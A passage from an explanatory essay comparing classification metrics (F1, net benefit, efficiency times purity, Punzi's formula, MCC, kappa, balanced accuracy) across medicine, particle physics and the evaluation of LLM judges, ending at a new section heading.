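Recalibrating the model's probabilities lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.76 but barely changed net benefit. The recalibrated model finds 13 more malignant tumours and wrongly flags 105 more benign ones, or 8.1 for each extra malignant tumour. A surgeon who uses a 10% threshold accepts up to nine, so the change is slightly worthwhile. F1 falls because, starting from 0.82, it rises only if the model adds fewer than about 1.4 false positives for each extra malignant tumour it finds.

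Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428, against 0.443 with the original model. The model's true negatives are the 296 women it spares advanced surgery they don't need, but it also misses 20 malignant tumours. If each miss counts as much as nine needless operations, the net saving is 116 operations, or 13 per 100 women.

The other criterion is that a measure should assess either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions, with proper weights for the harm of each error. According to Van Calster and colleagues, F1 fails because leaving out true negatives mixes the two. This judgement is more debatable, because precision and recall also leave out true negatives yet meet the criterion. Accuracy meets it too, although ranking models by accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. F1 can be shown mathematically to be improper, but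 the claim that it is the only measure to fail both criteria depends partly on how one applies the second.

Van Calster and colleagues also state that F1 is semi-proper if the decision threshold equals the prevalence. This is true of Youden's J but not of F1, because the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. Their evidence is a simulation with a prevalence of 0.304, in which the correct probabilities gave an F1 of 0.563. Half of that is about 0.28, which happens to be close to the prevalence.

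The two thresholds can also be far apart. The earlier classifier with four score groups had a best F1 of 0.625 at a prevalence of 0.01, so its best threshold is half that, 0.313. At a threshold of 0.01, the correct probabilities give an F1 of only 0.147, because the classifier flags everyone with a medium score or higher. Dividing every probability by 30 would leave only the "very high" group above the threshold and raise F1 to 0.625. Badly wrong probabilities would score much better than the correct ones, so F1 is improper at this threshold.

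### When F1 is useful in medicine

Some researchers recommend F1 when a disease is rare. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* cites, as an example, a study of screening for trisomies, conditions in which a fetus has an extra chromosome. Standard screening had high accuracy and a high AUROC despite poor sensitivity, because most pregnancies were unaffected. This is a good reason not to rely on accuracy, but sensitivity alone would have revealed the problem. The unaffected pregnancies are also easy to count, and a correct negative result matters to the parents.

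F1 is much easier to justify when the task is to mark abnormalities in an image, because a scan has no definite set of negatives. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide by a large group of image analysis experts, describes F-beta as suitable for object detection because it does not require true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues exclude lesion detection from their criticism for the same reason.

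F1 is almost universal in one such task, finding dividing cells in images of tumour tissue. Pathologists count these cells to help grade a tumour. In *Recent Advances in Automated Mitosis Detection in Digital Pathology*, Albahri, Kukuk and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 papers on automated methods and found that 59 reported F1. They warn that scores from different test set-ups are not comparable. For instance, an F1 of 0.96 on a test set that researchers split off themselves is not necessarily better than 0.72 in an official competition.

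Even here, F1 should be reported with precision and recall. Suppose a slide contains 100 dividing cells. One program finds 80 of them and wrongly marks 20 other cells, while another finds all 100 and wrongly marks 50. Both have an F1 of 0.80, but the first reports the correct total of 100 and the second reports 150, which could lead to a higher tumour grade.

F1 also suits segmentation, where a program outlines a structure such as a tumour. Each pixel inside the true outline is a positive, and researchers usually call F1 the Dice coefficient in this setting. True negatives can be counted, but their number depends on how much background the image includes. Cropping out background that the program correctly left unmarked doesn't change F1. The aim is to measure how well the program's outline overlaps the true one, so there may be no treatment decision from which to derive h.

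A high pixel-level F1 can hide missed lesions. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 10,000 pixels and nine of 10 pixels each. A program that outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the rest has an F1 of 0.996 for pixels but only 0.18 for tumours. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn against treating a detection problem as segmentation in this way. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) adds that F-beta does not reflect a structure's shape.

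When many scans contain no lesions, studies should report a separate measure of false positives alongside F1. *Anatomy-aware lymphoma lesion detection in whole-body PET/CT* plots sensitivity against the average number of false positives per scan, which shows how many false positives a radiologist would have to check.

The objections to F1 apply again once marks on a scan lead to decisions about patients. If any marked lesion leads to a biopsy, each patient either has cancer or doesn't, and doctors can count the true negatives, who are the healthy patients without marks. F1 can still help compare how well programs find lesions, but deciding whether to use a program requires the number of patients it would help and harm, and a value for h.

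## Why do particle physicists leave true negatives out?

Particle physicists leave true negatives out because correctly rejecting a background event adds nothing to the result of a measurement. They usually want to measure how often a process happens, or to find out whether it happens at all. Unlike a doctor, who has to make a decision about each patient, they rarely need to know what any particular collision produced.

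About one collision in a billion at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produces a Higgs boson, according to CERN's *How did we discover the Higgs boson?* The boson decays almost at once into particles that ordinary collisions also produce in large numbers, such as pairs of photons. Nobody can tell whether a given pair came from a Higgs boson, but physicists can calculate a mass from each pair. After enough collisions, the Higgs bosons appear as an excess of pairs near one mass.

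Event selection makes such an excess easier to see. A classifier keeps the collisions, or events, that look like signal and rejects those that look like background. Physicists then count the events that remain. They call the selection's recall "efficiency" and its precision "purity".

### From a square-root error to efficiency times purity

Suppose a selection keeps S signal events and B background events. Physicists observe only the total, S + B, and estimate S by subtracting the background they expect. Over many repeats of the experiment, a count with an average of N would typically vary by about √N due to chance. The estimate of S therefore has an error of √(S + B) and a relative error of √(S + B) / S.

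A smaller error means more information about the signal rate. Statisticians measure this as Fisher information, which here is one divided by the square of the error. For the relative error it is

S² / (S + B) = S × S / (S + B) = total signal × efficiency × purity.

The last step holds because S is the total signal times the efficiency, and S / (S + B) is the purity. The total signal is the same for every selection, so the selection with the highest product of efficiency and purity gives the smallest error. Valassi describes maximizing this product as a well-known strategy. Physicists used it in the 1990s, for example, to find the mass of the W boson from the rate at which a collider produced W boson pairs.

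In the running example, S is 900 and B is 450. The error is √1,350, or about 37 events, which is 4.1% of the signal. The information is 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.667, or 600, the same as 600 signal events would give with no background. The 8,550 rejected background events do not enter the calculation, so adding another 10,000 would not change the error.

The number of rejected events is also partly arbitrary. A fast filter called the trigger discards most collisions before anyone analyses them, and a loose preselection then removes more. One team might start with 10,000 events and another with a million, but if both end up with the same 900 signal and 450 background events, they get the same result. *ROC curves, AUC's and alternatives in HEP event selection* (Valassi, 2018) therefore calls the number of true negatives ill-defined as well as irrelevant. The trigger's output is limited, so its designers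 maximise the signal it keeps at a fixed output rate, much as precision at k fixes the number of search results.

### Why the product is not F1

F1 also combines efficiency and purity without counting true negatives, but it can be a poor guide to the error. The table compares two selections applied to data with 1,000 signal events.

| Selection | S | B | Efficiency | Purity | F1 | Efficiency × purity | Relative error |
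|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| Loose | 900 | 1,700 | 0.90 | 0.346 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 5.7% |

The loose and balanced selections both have an F1 of 0.50, but the loose selection has an error about 10% smaller. Physicists would need about 25% more data to match that error with the balanced selection.

The product of precision and recall is the square of their geometric mean, so the two rank selections in the same order. F1 can rank them in the opposite order. In an earlier example, a classifier with a precision of 0.25 and perfect recall had a lower F1 (0.40) than one with 0.45 for both (0.45). But with 1,000 signal events, the first would give a more accurate measurement of the rate, with an error of 6.3% against 7.0%.

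The product also gives a rule for choosing a threshold. Suppose a slightly lower threshold adds n events, a share p of which are signal. S² then grows by a fraction of about 2pn/S, and S + B grows by a fraction of n/(S + B). The information rises if the first fraction is larger, which happens when p is more than half the current purity. For F1 to rise, p had to be more than half the current F1.

The number of extra background events worth accepting for each extra signal event is therefore 2/purity − 1. This is 3 for the balanced selection and 4.8 for the loose one, whereas judged by F1 it would be 3 for both. Physicists don't have to decide how bad a false positive is compared with a missed signal event, because the random error on the count determines that trade-off.

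The product also explains why, in an earlier example, two classifiers had the same geometric mean but choosing between them by coin toss gave a lower one. The lower mean reflects a real loss in a counting experiment, so it is not the point in favour of F1 that it seemed to be. If the 100 positives of that example are signal events, each classifier gives an error of 25% and the mixture gives 27%. The error is larger because the coin toss puts events from a fairly pure selection and a much less pure one into the same count.

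### Fits over many bins

Physicists often avoid a single threshold by dividing events into bins and measuring the signal rate in each. If the bins are independent, the total information is the sum of the information from each bin. The table shows this for the four-group classifier from the section on thresholds, with 1,000 signal and 99,000 background events.

| Score | Signal | Background | Purity | Information, S²/(S + B) |
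|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 500 | 99 | 0.835 | 417.4 |
| High | 300 | 990 | 0.233 | 69.8 |
| Medium | 150 | 9,900 | 0.015 | 2.2 |
| Low | 50 | 88,011 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The best single count uses only the "very high" group and has a relative error of 4.9%. Adding the "high" group to that count would raise the error to 5.4%. If physicists instead keep all four groups in separate bins, the total information is 489 and the error falls to 4.5%. The "high" group helps when it has its own bin because its background is no longer mixed with the purest events.

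Valassi calls the share of the available information that an analysis obtains the Fisher Information Part (FIP). The available information is what an ideal classifier would give by keeping all the signal and rejecting all the background. For a single count, FIP equals efficiency times purity. For a fit of the signal rate that keeps every event, it is the average purity of the bins, weighted by their signal:

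FIP = Σ(signal in bin × purity of bin) / total signal.

Here it is 0.489, against 0.417 for the best single count.

Such a fit rejects nothing, so it has no true negatives. Background that is easy to recognise lands in the lowest bin instead, where it has almost no effect on the measurement. Doubling this background would lower the total information by only about 0.01.

Measuring a mass is more complicated because signal events are not equally useful. The signal forms a peak in the distribution of measured masses. A small change in the particle's true mass alters the number of events most on the steep sides of the peak, and hardly at all at the top or in the tails. *Optimising HEP parameter fits via Monte Carlo weight derivative regression* (Valassi, 2020) therefore weights each event by the square of its sensitivity, the relative change in its probability when the mass changes slightly.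 Background events have no sensitivity and only dilute the signal in their bin.

In simulated data from Valassi's talk on ROC curves, a mass measurement had an error of 0.200 with an ideal classifier. The table shows the errors for more realistic analyses and the FIP that each error implies.

| Analysis | Error on the mass | FIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the mass distribution, keep all events | 0.292 | 0.47 |
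| Fit the mass distribution after the best cut on the classifier score | 0.254 | 0.62 |
| Fit mass and classifier score together, keep all events | 0.233 | 0.74 |

Using the score to sort events into bins worked better than using it to reject them.

A classifier evaluated this way can sometimes be trained with an existing method. A decision tree repeatedly splits data into purer groups, often choosing the splits by a standard criterion called Gini impurity. Valassi showed that, for measurements of a signal rate, this is equivalent to choosing the splits that add the most Fisher information. *Tree boosting for learning EFT parameters* (2021) repeats the result and builds on it to train trees for other parameters.

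### Valassi's case against the AUROC

A classifier with a higher AUROC can give a less accurate measurement. *Fisher information metrics for binary classifier evaluation and training* (Valassi, 2018) compares two classifiers, one with an AUROC of 0.90 and the other with 0.75. The first gives the smaller error on a rate measured by counting when half the events are signal, but the second does when 5% are signal.

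An earlier version of Valassi's talk compares two classifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.80, this time for a fit to the score distribution. With one signal event per five background events, their FIPs are 0.63 and 0.33, so the second classifier's error is about 38% larger than the first's. With five signal events per background event, the FIPs are 0.87 and 0.93, so the second classifier has the smaller error.

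The ranking changes because purity depends on prevalence, while the ROC curve does not. Physicists therefore need to know the prevalence before they can choose the best classifier. They usually know it for a known process, because the laws of physics fix how often the process occurs in given collisions and earlier experiments have measured the rate. Doctors can't rely on a fixed prevalence, because the prevalence of a disease can change during an epidemic.

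Valassi also argues, less convincingly, that the AUROC is of limited relevance because it depends on true negatives. The false positive rate has TN in its denominator, but multiplying it by the total background gives B, which physicists need, and Valassi calculates FIP from the ROC curve and the prevalence. The AUROC's real faults are that it ignores prevalence and averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Neither fault matters when comparing two classifiers if one's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, because the AUROC and FIP then favour the same classifier.

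### Searches for new particles

Efficiency times purity doesn't help in a search for a particle that may not exist, because physicists can't calculate purity without knowing how much signal to expect.

One common alternative is S/√B, which compares the signal with the typical variation of the background. The unknown signal rate multiplies every selection's score by the same factor, so it does not affect the ranking. But Punzi's *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization* shows that the formula fails when B is small. A selection with 0.1 expected signal events and 0.00001 expected background events scores about 32, while one with 10 and 1 scores only 10. Yet the higher-scoring selection would probably find nothing even if the particle existed.

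Punzi instead asks how small a signal an experiment could reliably detect. With background alone, the count varies by √B, so a discovery requires an excess of a√B, where a is usually 5. (A chance excess that large has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million.) If the particle exists, the count varies by √(S + B) around its higher average. For a discovery to be likely, S must exceed a√B by some multiple b of that variation:

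S = a√B + b√(S + B).

Setting b equal to a and solving gives S = a² + 2a√B. To obtain this many selected signal events, the collisions must produce (a² + 2a√B) / efficiency of them. The best selection makes that number as small as possible, so it maximises

efficiency / (a/2 + √B).

The experiment will probably discover a true signal at least this large, and if it finds nothing, it can rule out a signal of that size. With a = 5, Punzi's formula gives the selection with 10 expected signal events and 1 expected background event a score about 70 times as high as the one that S/√B ranks higher.

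The formula depends on the absolute number of background events. The next table compares a loose selection, which has an efficiency of 0.80, with a strict one, which has an efficiency of 0.40 and a tenth of the background.

| Dataset | Background: loose / strict | Signal events the collisions must produce: loose / strict |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 / 0.1 | 44 / 70 |
| 1,000 times larger | 1,000 / 100 | 427 / 313 |

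The loose selection is better for the small dataset and the strict one for the large dataset, although neither classifier has changed. Neither F1 nor efficiency times purity can reflect this, because both stay the same when all four counts are multiplied by 1,000. The number of rejected background events still doesn't affect which selection is better.

Punzi's formula approximates the distribution of counts with a bell curve. This is less accurate at the five-sigma level, so the paper gives a corrected version for such cases. *Sensitivity optimization of multichannel searches for new signals* (Punzi, 2020) extends the approach to searches that combine several channels.

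### Where the argument stops

The argument that true negatives are irrelevant applies to event selection. Physicists also use classifiers within a single event, for instance to decide whether a track in the detector came from a real particle or a chance alignment of signals. Every particle in the event matters for this task, and Valassi tentatively counts correctly rejected false tracks as relevant. This makes the ROC curve more useful, although Valassi leaves open whether the area under the curve is also more useful.

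The derivation also assumes that systematic errors, which more data would not average out, are small. A wrong estimate of the expected background is one example. If the background estimate has a relative uncertainty d, the error on the signal becomes √(S + B + d²B²). The table shows the effect on the two selections with equal F1.

| Uncertainty on the background | Error, balanced selection | Error, loose selection |
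|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The loose selection loses its advantage once the uncertainty exceeds about 1.8%, because it keeps more than three times as much background. Valassi points out that systematic errors matter more as datasets grow, and says that no universal formula then applies.

Rejected events can matter when physicists use them to estimate the background, often from sidebands, which are ranges of mass on either side of the signal peak that contain almost only background. *Amplitude analysis of the charmed baryon decay Lambda_c+ to p K_S^0 pi0* (2026) uses a sideband to determine the amount and shape of the background under the peak. *LDMX* (2025), which describes a planned search for dark matter, proposes reversing one selection requirement to collect a sample rich in a particular background.

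The size of such a sample affects the result. If the balanced selection's 500 background events have to be estimated from a sideband that also contains 500, the error on the signal rate rises from 6.3% to 7.7%. With 5,000 events in the sideband, it would be 6.5%. Sideband events help because they resemble the background under the peak, and often pass the classifier and fail only the mass requirement. The total number of true negatives is still not useful, because even a billion collisions that look nothing like the signal would not improve the estimate.

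### What physicists do now

In recent papers, physicists mostly choose a formula according to whether anyone has already measured the signal. Abumusabh, Adachi and colleagues (2026), in *Measurements of the branching fractions of Λc+ → ΛK+π0*, studied two decays of the same particle with the Belle and Belle II detectors in Japan. They maximised S/√(S + B), the square root of the information derived above, for the decay that another experiment had already measured. They used Punzi's formula with a = 5 for the other decay, which nobody had observed and for which theoretical predictions differed widely. They then observed that decay with a significance of more than ten standard deviations.

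The LHCb collaboration at CERN made the same division in *Improved branching-fraction measurements of B0(s) → K0Sh+h'− decays* (2026), using Punzi's formula only for the one decay it had not yet observed. LDMX uses the formula with a = 3, the conventional level for evidence of a new effect. *Punzi-loss* (2021) describes the formula as widely used and adapts it for training neural networks.

Neutrino experiments use the measurement formula too. *Measurement of muon neutrino induced charged current interactions without charged pions* (2025) maximises S/√(S + B), and *Search for an Anomalous Excess of Single Photons* (2025) maximises efficiency times purity, which ranks event selections in the same order.

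Some analyses need a purer sample than maximizing these formulas would give. The charmed baryon analysis mentioned above multiplies S/√(S + B) by purity because it studies the detailed pattern of the decay as well as its rate. This extra factor would reverse the ranking of the two selections with equal F1, putting the balanced one first.

Other papers use efficiency and purity only as descriptions. *First search for sterile neutrino oscillation leading to νμ disappearance* (2026) reports one selection with 48% efficiency and 82% purity, and another with 77% and 92%, but does not use these figures to extract its physics results. *Measurements of electroweak penguins and B decays to final states* (2026) describes a search that fits the distribution of classifier scores in ten categories of events, as in the binned fits above.

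*Full-event anomaly detection for new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider* (2026) and *Revealing irregularities through distributional discrepancies in latent space via Stein-witness estimation* (2026) still report the AUROC as a summary of how well their methods separate signal from background. To estimate the gain for a search, however, they divide the efficiency by the square root of the false positive rate. This ratio is the factor by which a selection improves S/√B, and the second paper notes that it works only if there is far more background than signal and physicists know the expected background accurately.

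*VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), a guide to machine learning in physics, defines the AUROC alongside efficiency and purity. It defines background rejection as one minus the false positive rate, rather than one divided by that rate, so the rejection in the running example would be 0.95 instead of 20.

Some evaluations score the measurement itself rather than the classifier. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams estimated the amount of Higgs signal in simulated data and gave a range that should contain the true value 68% of the time. The organisers distorted the data with six kinds of systematic error of unknown size. They rewarded narrow ranges and penalised teams whose ranges contained the true value too often or too rarely. The score therefore depended on how well teams handled systematic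 errors, which efficiency times purity leaves out.

### Retrieval, medicine and physics compared

Valassi concludes that event selection is closer to information retrieval than to medicine, because background events and irrelevant documents are both just a nuisance, while healthy patients matter as much as ill ones. This explains why physics and retrieval both use efficiency and purity, but the two fields weigh them differently. In retrieval, the trade-off depends on the searcher's patience, which is a matter of preference, as is the doctor's threshold for treatment used to calculate net benefit. In a counting experiment with small systematic errors, the trade-off follows from the mathematics of random counts.

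The prevalences in the table come from Valassi and are only rough guides. The figure for physics applies before the trigger and preselection remove most of the background.

| | Information retrieval | Medicine | Particle physics (event selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical prevalence | Below 1 in 1,000 | Often fairly balanced; 1 in 150 counts as highly skewed | About 1 in a billion for Higgs bosons at the LHC |
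| Value of a correct rejection | None to the searcher | Can spare a healthy person further tests or treatment | None to the result, unless the event helps to estimate the background |
| Usual measures | Precision, recall, precision at k, average precision | Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC, net benefit | Efficiency × purity or S/√(S + B) for measurements; Punzi's formula for searches |
| What sets the trade-off | How many irrelevant results the searcher will read | The harm of needless treatment compared with the benefit of needed treatment | The random error on the count, plus any systematic error |

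## Do measures that count true negatives work better?

F1 depends on which class we call positive. Suppose a test set has 95 positives and 5 negatives, and a classifier labels every case positive. Its F1 is 190/195, or 0.974. If we call the rare class positive instead, the classifier finds none of the five positives with the same decisions, and its F1 is 0. In the running example, swapping the labels raises F1 from 0.766 to 0.969.

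Accuracy, Youden's J, Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient stay the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped, because their formulas treat true positives and true negatives alike. Critics of F1 usually recommend J, kappa, the Matthews coefficient or balanced accuracy, which is a rescaled version of J.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the true classes and the classifier's decisions, with both coded as ones and zeros:

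MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The MCC is 1 if every decision is correct, −1 if every decision is wrong, and 0 on average for a coin toss. It is 0.746 in the running example.

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) makes the best-known case for MCC. It presents six invented classifiers, all of them poor, and argues that only MCC reveals this in every case. The table adds the F1 score that results from labelling every case positive.

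| Case | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.947 | −0.03 | 0.953 |
| A2 | 5 | 70 | 6 | 19 | 0.24 | 0.116 | −0.24 | 0.857 |
| B1 | 47 | 3 | 45 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.662 | 0.07 | 0.667 |
| B2 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 46 | 0.56 | 0.313 | 0.17 | 0.667 |
| C1 | 9 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.167 | −0.19 | 0.182 |
| C2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.286 | 0.31 | 0.198 |

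Accuracy looks good in A1 and C2, and F1 looks good in A1 and fairly good in B1. In A1 the classifier flags 99 of 100 patients, and the only one it clears is ill. (The paper's text says that it recognised one healthy patient, but the counts show none.)

The examples show that F1 is misleading without a baseline. In both A1 and B1, F1 is slightly lower than the score for flagging everything, so a reader who knew the prevalence could tell that neither score is good. Chicco and Jurman also describe MCC as the only measure that is high only when the classifier gets most positives and most negatives right. J has this property too, since it cannot exceed recall or specificity. J lies between −0.17 and 0.17 in the six cases.

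Their example with real data uses gene activity in colon tissue from 40 patients with cancer and 22 healthy people. Gradient boosting had the highest MCC, but a nearest-neighbour method had the highest F1 score.

| Method | Recall | Specificity | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Chicco and Jurman prefer the MCC ranking because gradient boosting does reasonably well on both classes. But at these rates, switching to nearest neighbours would find about 2.8 more of the 40 cancers and wrongly flag about 3.7 more of the 22 healthy people, or about 1.3 false alarms per extra cancer found. A doctor who accepts nine false alarms per extra cancer would choose nearest neighbours, which also has the higher F1 score. Like F1, MCC has no parameter for the harm of each error.

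### MCC also depends on prevalence

If q is the prevalence and s is the share of items flagged, the formula for MCC simplifies to

MCC = J × √(q(1 − q) / (s(1 − s))).

If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, J does not change with prevalence, but the square root does. The table keeps recall at 0.90 and the false positive rate at 0.05.

| Prevalence | F1 | Kappa | MCC | J | Share of flags that are false |
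|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.923 | 0.850 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.850 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.360 | 0.850 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.122 | 0.850 | 98% |

As prevalence falls, MCC drops more slowly than F1, but a classifier can still lose most of its score. The ranking of classifiers by MCC can also reverse. Suppose one classifier has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and another has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.01. On balanced data, the first has an MCC of 0.85 and the second 0.72. At a prevalence of 0.01, their MCCs are 0.27 and 0.53. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) shows that, on an ROC plot, classifiers with equal MCC lie on ellipses whose shape depends on prevalence.

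When negatives are very numerous, counting them makes little difference to MCC. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that kappa and MCC are two different means of the same pair of quantities. Writing D for TP × TN − FP × FN, these are

D / (positives × unflagged items) and D / (negatives × flagged items).

Kappa is the harmonic mean of these two quantities, and MCC is their geometric mean if the classifier is better than chance. As TN grows and the other counts stay the same, the left quantity approaches recall and the right one approaches precision. Kappa therefore approaches F1, as shown earlier, and MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall. The table shows this for a classifier that flags 400 items and finds all 100 positives.

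| True negatives | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.250 |
| 1,000 | 0.323 | 0.439 |
| 100,000 | 0.399 | 0.499 |
| Limit | 0.400 (F1) | 0.500 (geometric mean) |

*The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (Crall, 2023) proves the limit in its title, which holds as the number of true negatives grows, and a later version adds a computer-checked proof. Crall was interested in object detection, where true negatives are the boxes a program correctly didn't draw, which can't be counted. Ecologists already knew the result under other names. They wanted a comparison of where two meadow flowers grow to stay the same after adding sites in swamps and cities, where neither grows.

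In this limit, ranking classifiers by MCC is the same as ranking them by the product of precision and recall, which particle physicists maximise when they measure a signal rate. MCC then differs from F1 only in using the geometric mean of precision and recall instead of the harmonic mean, and neither mean depends on true negatives.

### Can kappa reward a worse classifier?

Delgado and Tibau argue that kappa is unsuitable for comparing classifiers because it can rise as a classifier gets worse. In their simplest example, TP, FP and TN are all 1 and the number of missed positives grows.

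| Missed positives | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.207 | −0.300 |
| 9 | −0.154 | −0.400 |
| 99 | −0.020 | −0.490 |

MCC falls steadily, but kappa starts to rise after about four misses and approaches zero, the score for guessing.

This flaw has little practical effect with two classes. In the example, kappa rises only while it is negative, meaning the classifier is worse than chance. For any classifier better than chance, adding missed positives lowers kappa's numerator and raises its denominator, so kappa falls. Each row of the example also has more positives than the last, so the test set changes. On a fixed test set with two classes, turning a correct decision into an error always lowers kappa. The classifier in Delgado and Tibau's three-class example is also worse than chance.

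### Balanced accuracy and AI judges

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, or (J + 1)/2. It ranks classifiers exactly as J does, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In the running example it is 0.925. Opitz describes it as the accuracy a classifier would have if both classes were equally common. Opitz also reviews several popular measures and finds that only balanced accuracy does not change with prevalence.

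In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend this measure for choosing AI judges. A judge is a classifier, usually a language model, that labels other AI models' responses, for example as violating a safety policy or not. Developers choose a judge by testing it on a "golden set" of responses with known labels, then run it on several models' responses and compare the share it flags for each model.

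Suppose a model violates the policy in a share x of its responses. A judge with recall t and false positive rate f then flags a share

y = tx + f(1 − x) = f + Jx.

The difference between two models' flagged rates is J times the difference between their true rates. With t = 0.90 and f = 0.05, models with true rates of 2% and 4% have flagged rates of 6.7% and 8.4%, so a gap of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.7. A judge with a J of 0.20 would shrink it to 0.4. Collot and colleagues conclude that developers should pick the judge with the highest J, whatever the share of violations in the golden set.

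They give two real comparisons, each on 1,000 responses. The table adds MCC, and F1 where they do not emphasise it.

| Judge | Positives in golden set | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.3% | 0.759 | 0.145 | 0.452 | 0.807 | 0.427 |
| B | 8.3% | 0.566 | 0.075 | 0.472 | 0.746 | 0.423 |
| C | 20% | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.370 | 0.613 | 0.353 |
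| D | 20% | 0.200 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.408 |

Collot and colleagues consider A better than B and C better than D. But F1 ranks B above A, and accuracy ranks B above A and D above C.

However, the argument from J leaves out random variation. If a judge labels n independent responses from a model, the flagged rate varies by about √(y(1 − y)/n). The size of a small difference between two models, relative to this variation, is therefore proportional to J/√(y(1 − y)), and false alarms increase the variation. For a given true rate, this ratio is proportional to MCC. Judge C would need about a third more responses than D to detect a small difference between models with true rates near 20%, even though C has the higher balanced accuracy.

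A and B are almost equally good by this standard when the true rates are near 8.3%. If the rates were near 1%, A would need 11% more responses than B, but at 30%, B would need over 20% more than A. The best judge for a limited sample therefore depends on how common the behaviour is, and can't be identified using a measure that ignores prevalence.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges, each used to rank five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. For each measure, they recorded how often using it to choose a judge gave the one that ranked the models best, and how much ranking accuracy developers lost on average by using it.

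| Measure used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of model pairs that the judge puts in the right order. F1 loses almost three times as much ranking accuracy as balanced accuracy does. (The paper's text gives 30–50% more error for accuracy and F1, which does not match its table.) Balanced accuracy also has the smallest loss when violations are rare in the golden set.

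The simulation probably exaggerates this advantage because many of its judges are worse than those developers usually choose between. It draws recall and the false positive rate independently between 0 and 1, so half the judges flag a larger share of harmless responses than of violations. Seven in eight scenarios include at least one such judge. These judges are easy to rule out using J, which is negative for them, but their F1 can still be high if they flag many responses.

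### Correcting an observed rate

Developers often want the true rate itself. They can find it with the correction described earlier for document review, which follows from the equation for y:

x = (y − f) / J.

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses its accuracy.

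Dividing by J magnifies any error in the flagged rate. An error of 1 percentage point in y becomes 1.2 points in x when J is 0.85, and 5 points when J is 0.20. The variance of x is proportional to 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. This is the clearest reason to care about J. The correction can't be computed from precision alone or F1 alone.

Errors in f matter too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether two comments from reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones, so J was 0.84. If such a judge flagged 10% of a large set of pairs as similar, the corrected rate would be 8.1%. It would be 6.9% if the judge had wrongly matched 4 of the 94 pairs, and 9.3% if it had wrongly matched 2. If the judge flagged 3% of the large set, the corrected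 rate would be slightly negative.

The correction cannot make up for a judge that misses too many defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, using a judge that recognised only about a fifth of known kinds of defect. In one case the judge flagged nothing, and dividing zero by any recall still gives zero. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate.

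The problem is more serious when the judge's error rates differ between the models it compares. Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of 0.05 for both models, but a recall of 0.90 for model X and only 0.70 for model Y, perhaps because Y resembles the judge. If X violates the policy in 10% of responses and Y in 12%, the judge flags 13.5% of X's responses and 12.8% of Y's. Correcting both figures with X's error rates gives 10% for X and 9.2% for Y, so Y still looks better even though it violates the policy more often.

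Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two language models answered test questions, and other language models judged whether the answers were correct. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, and another judge had 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on a shared correction. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes constant error rates.

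### When the flags themselves matter

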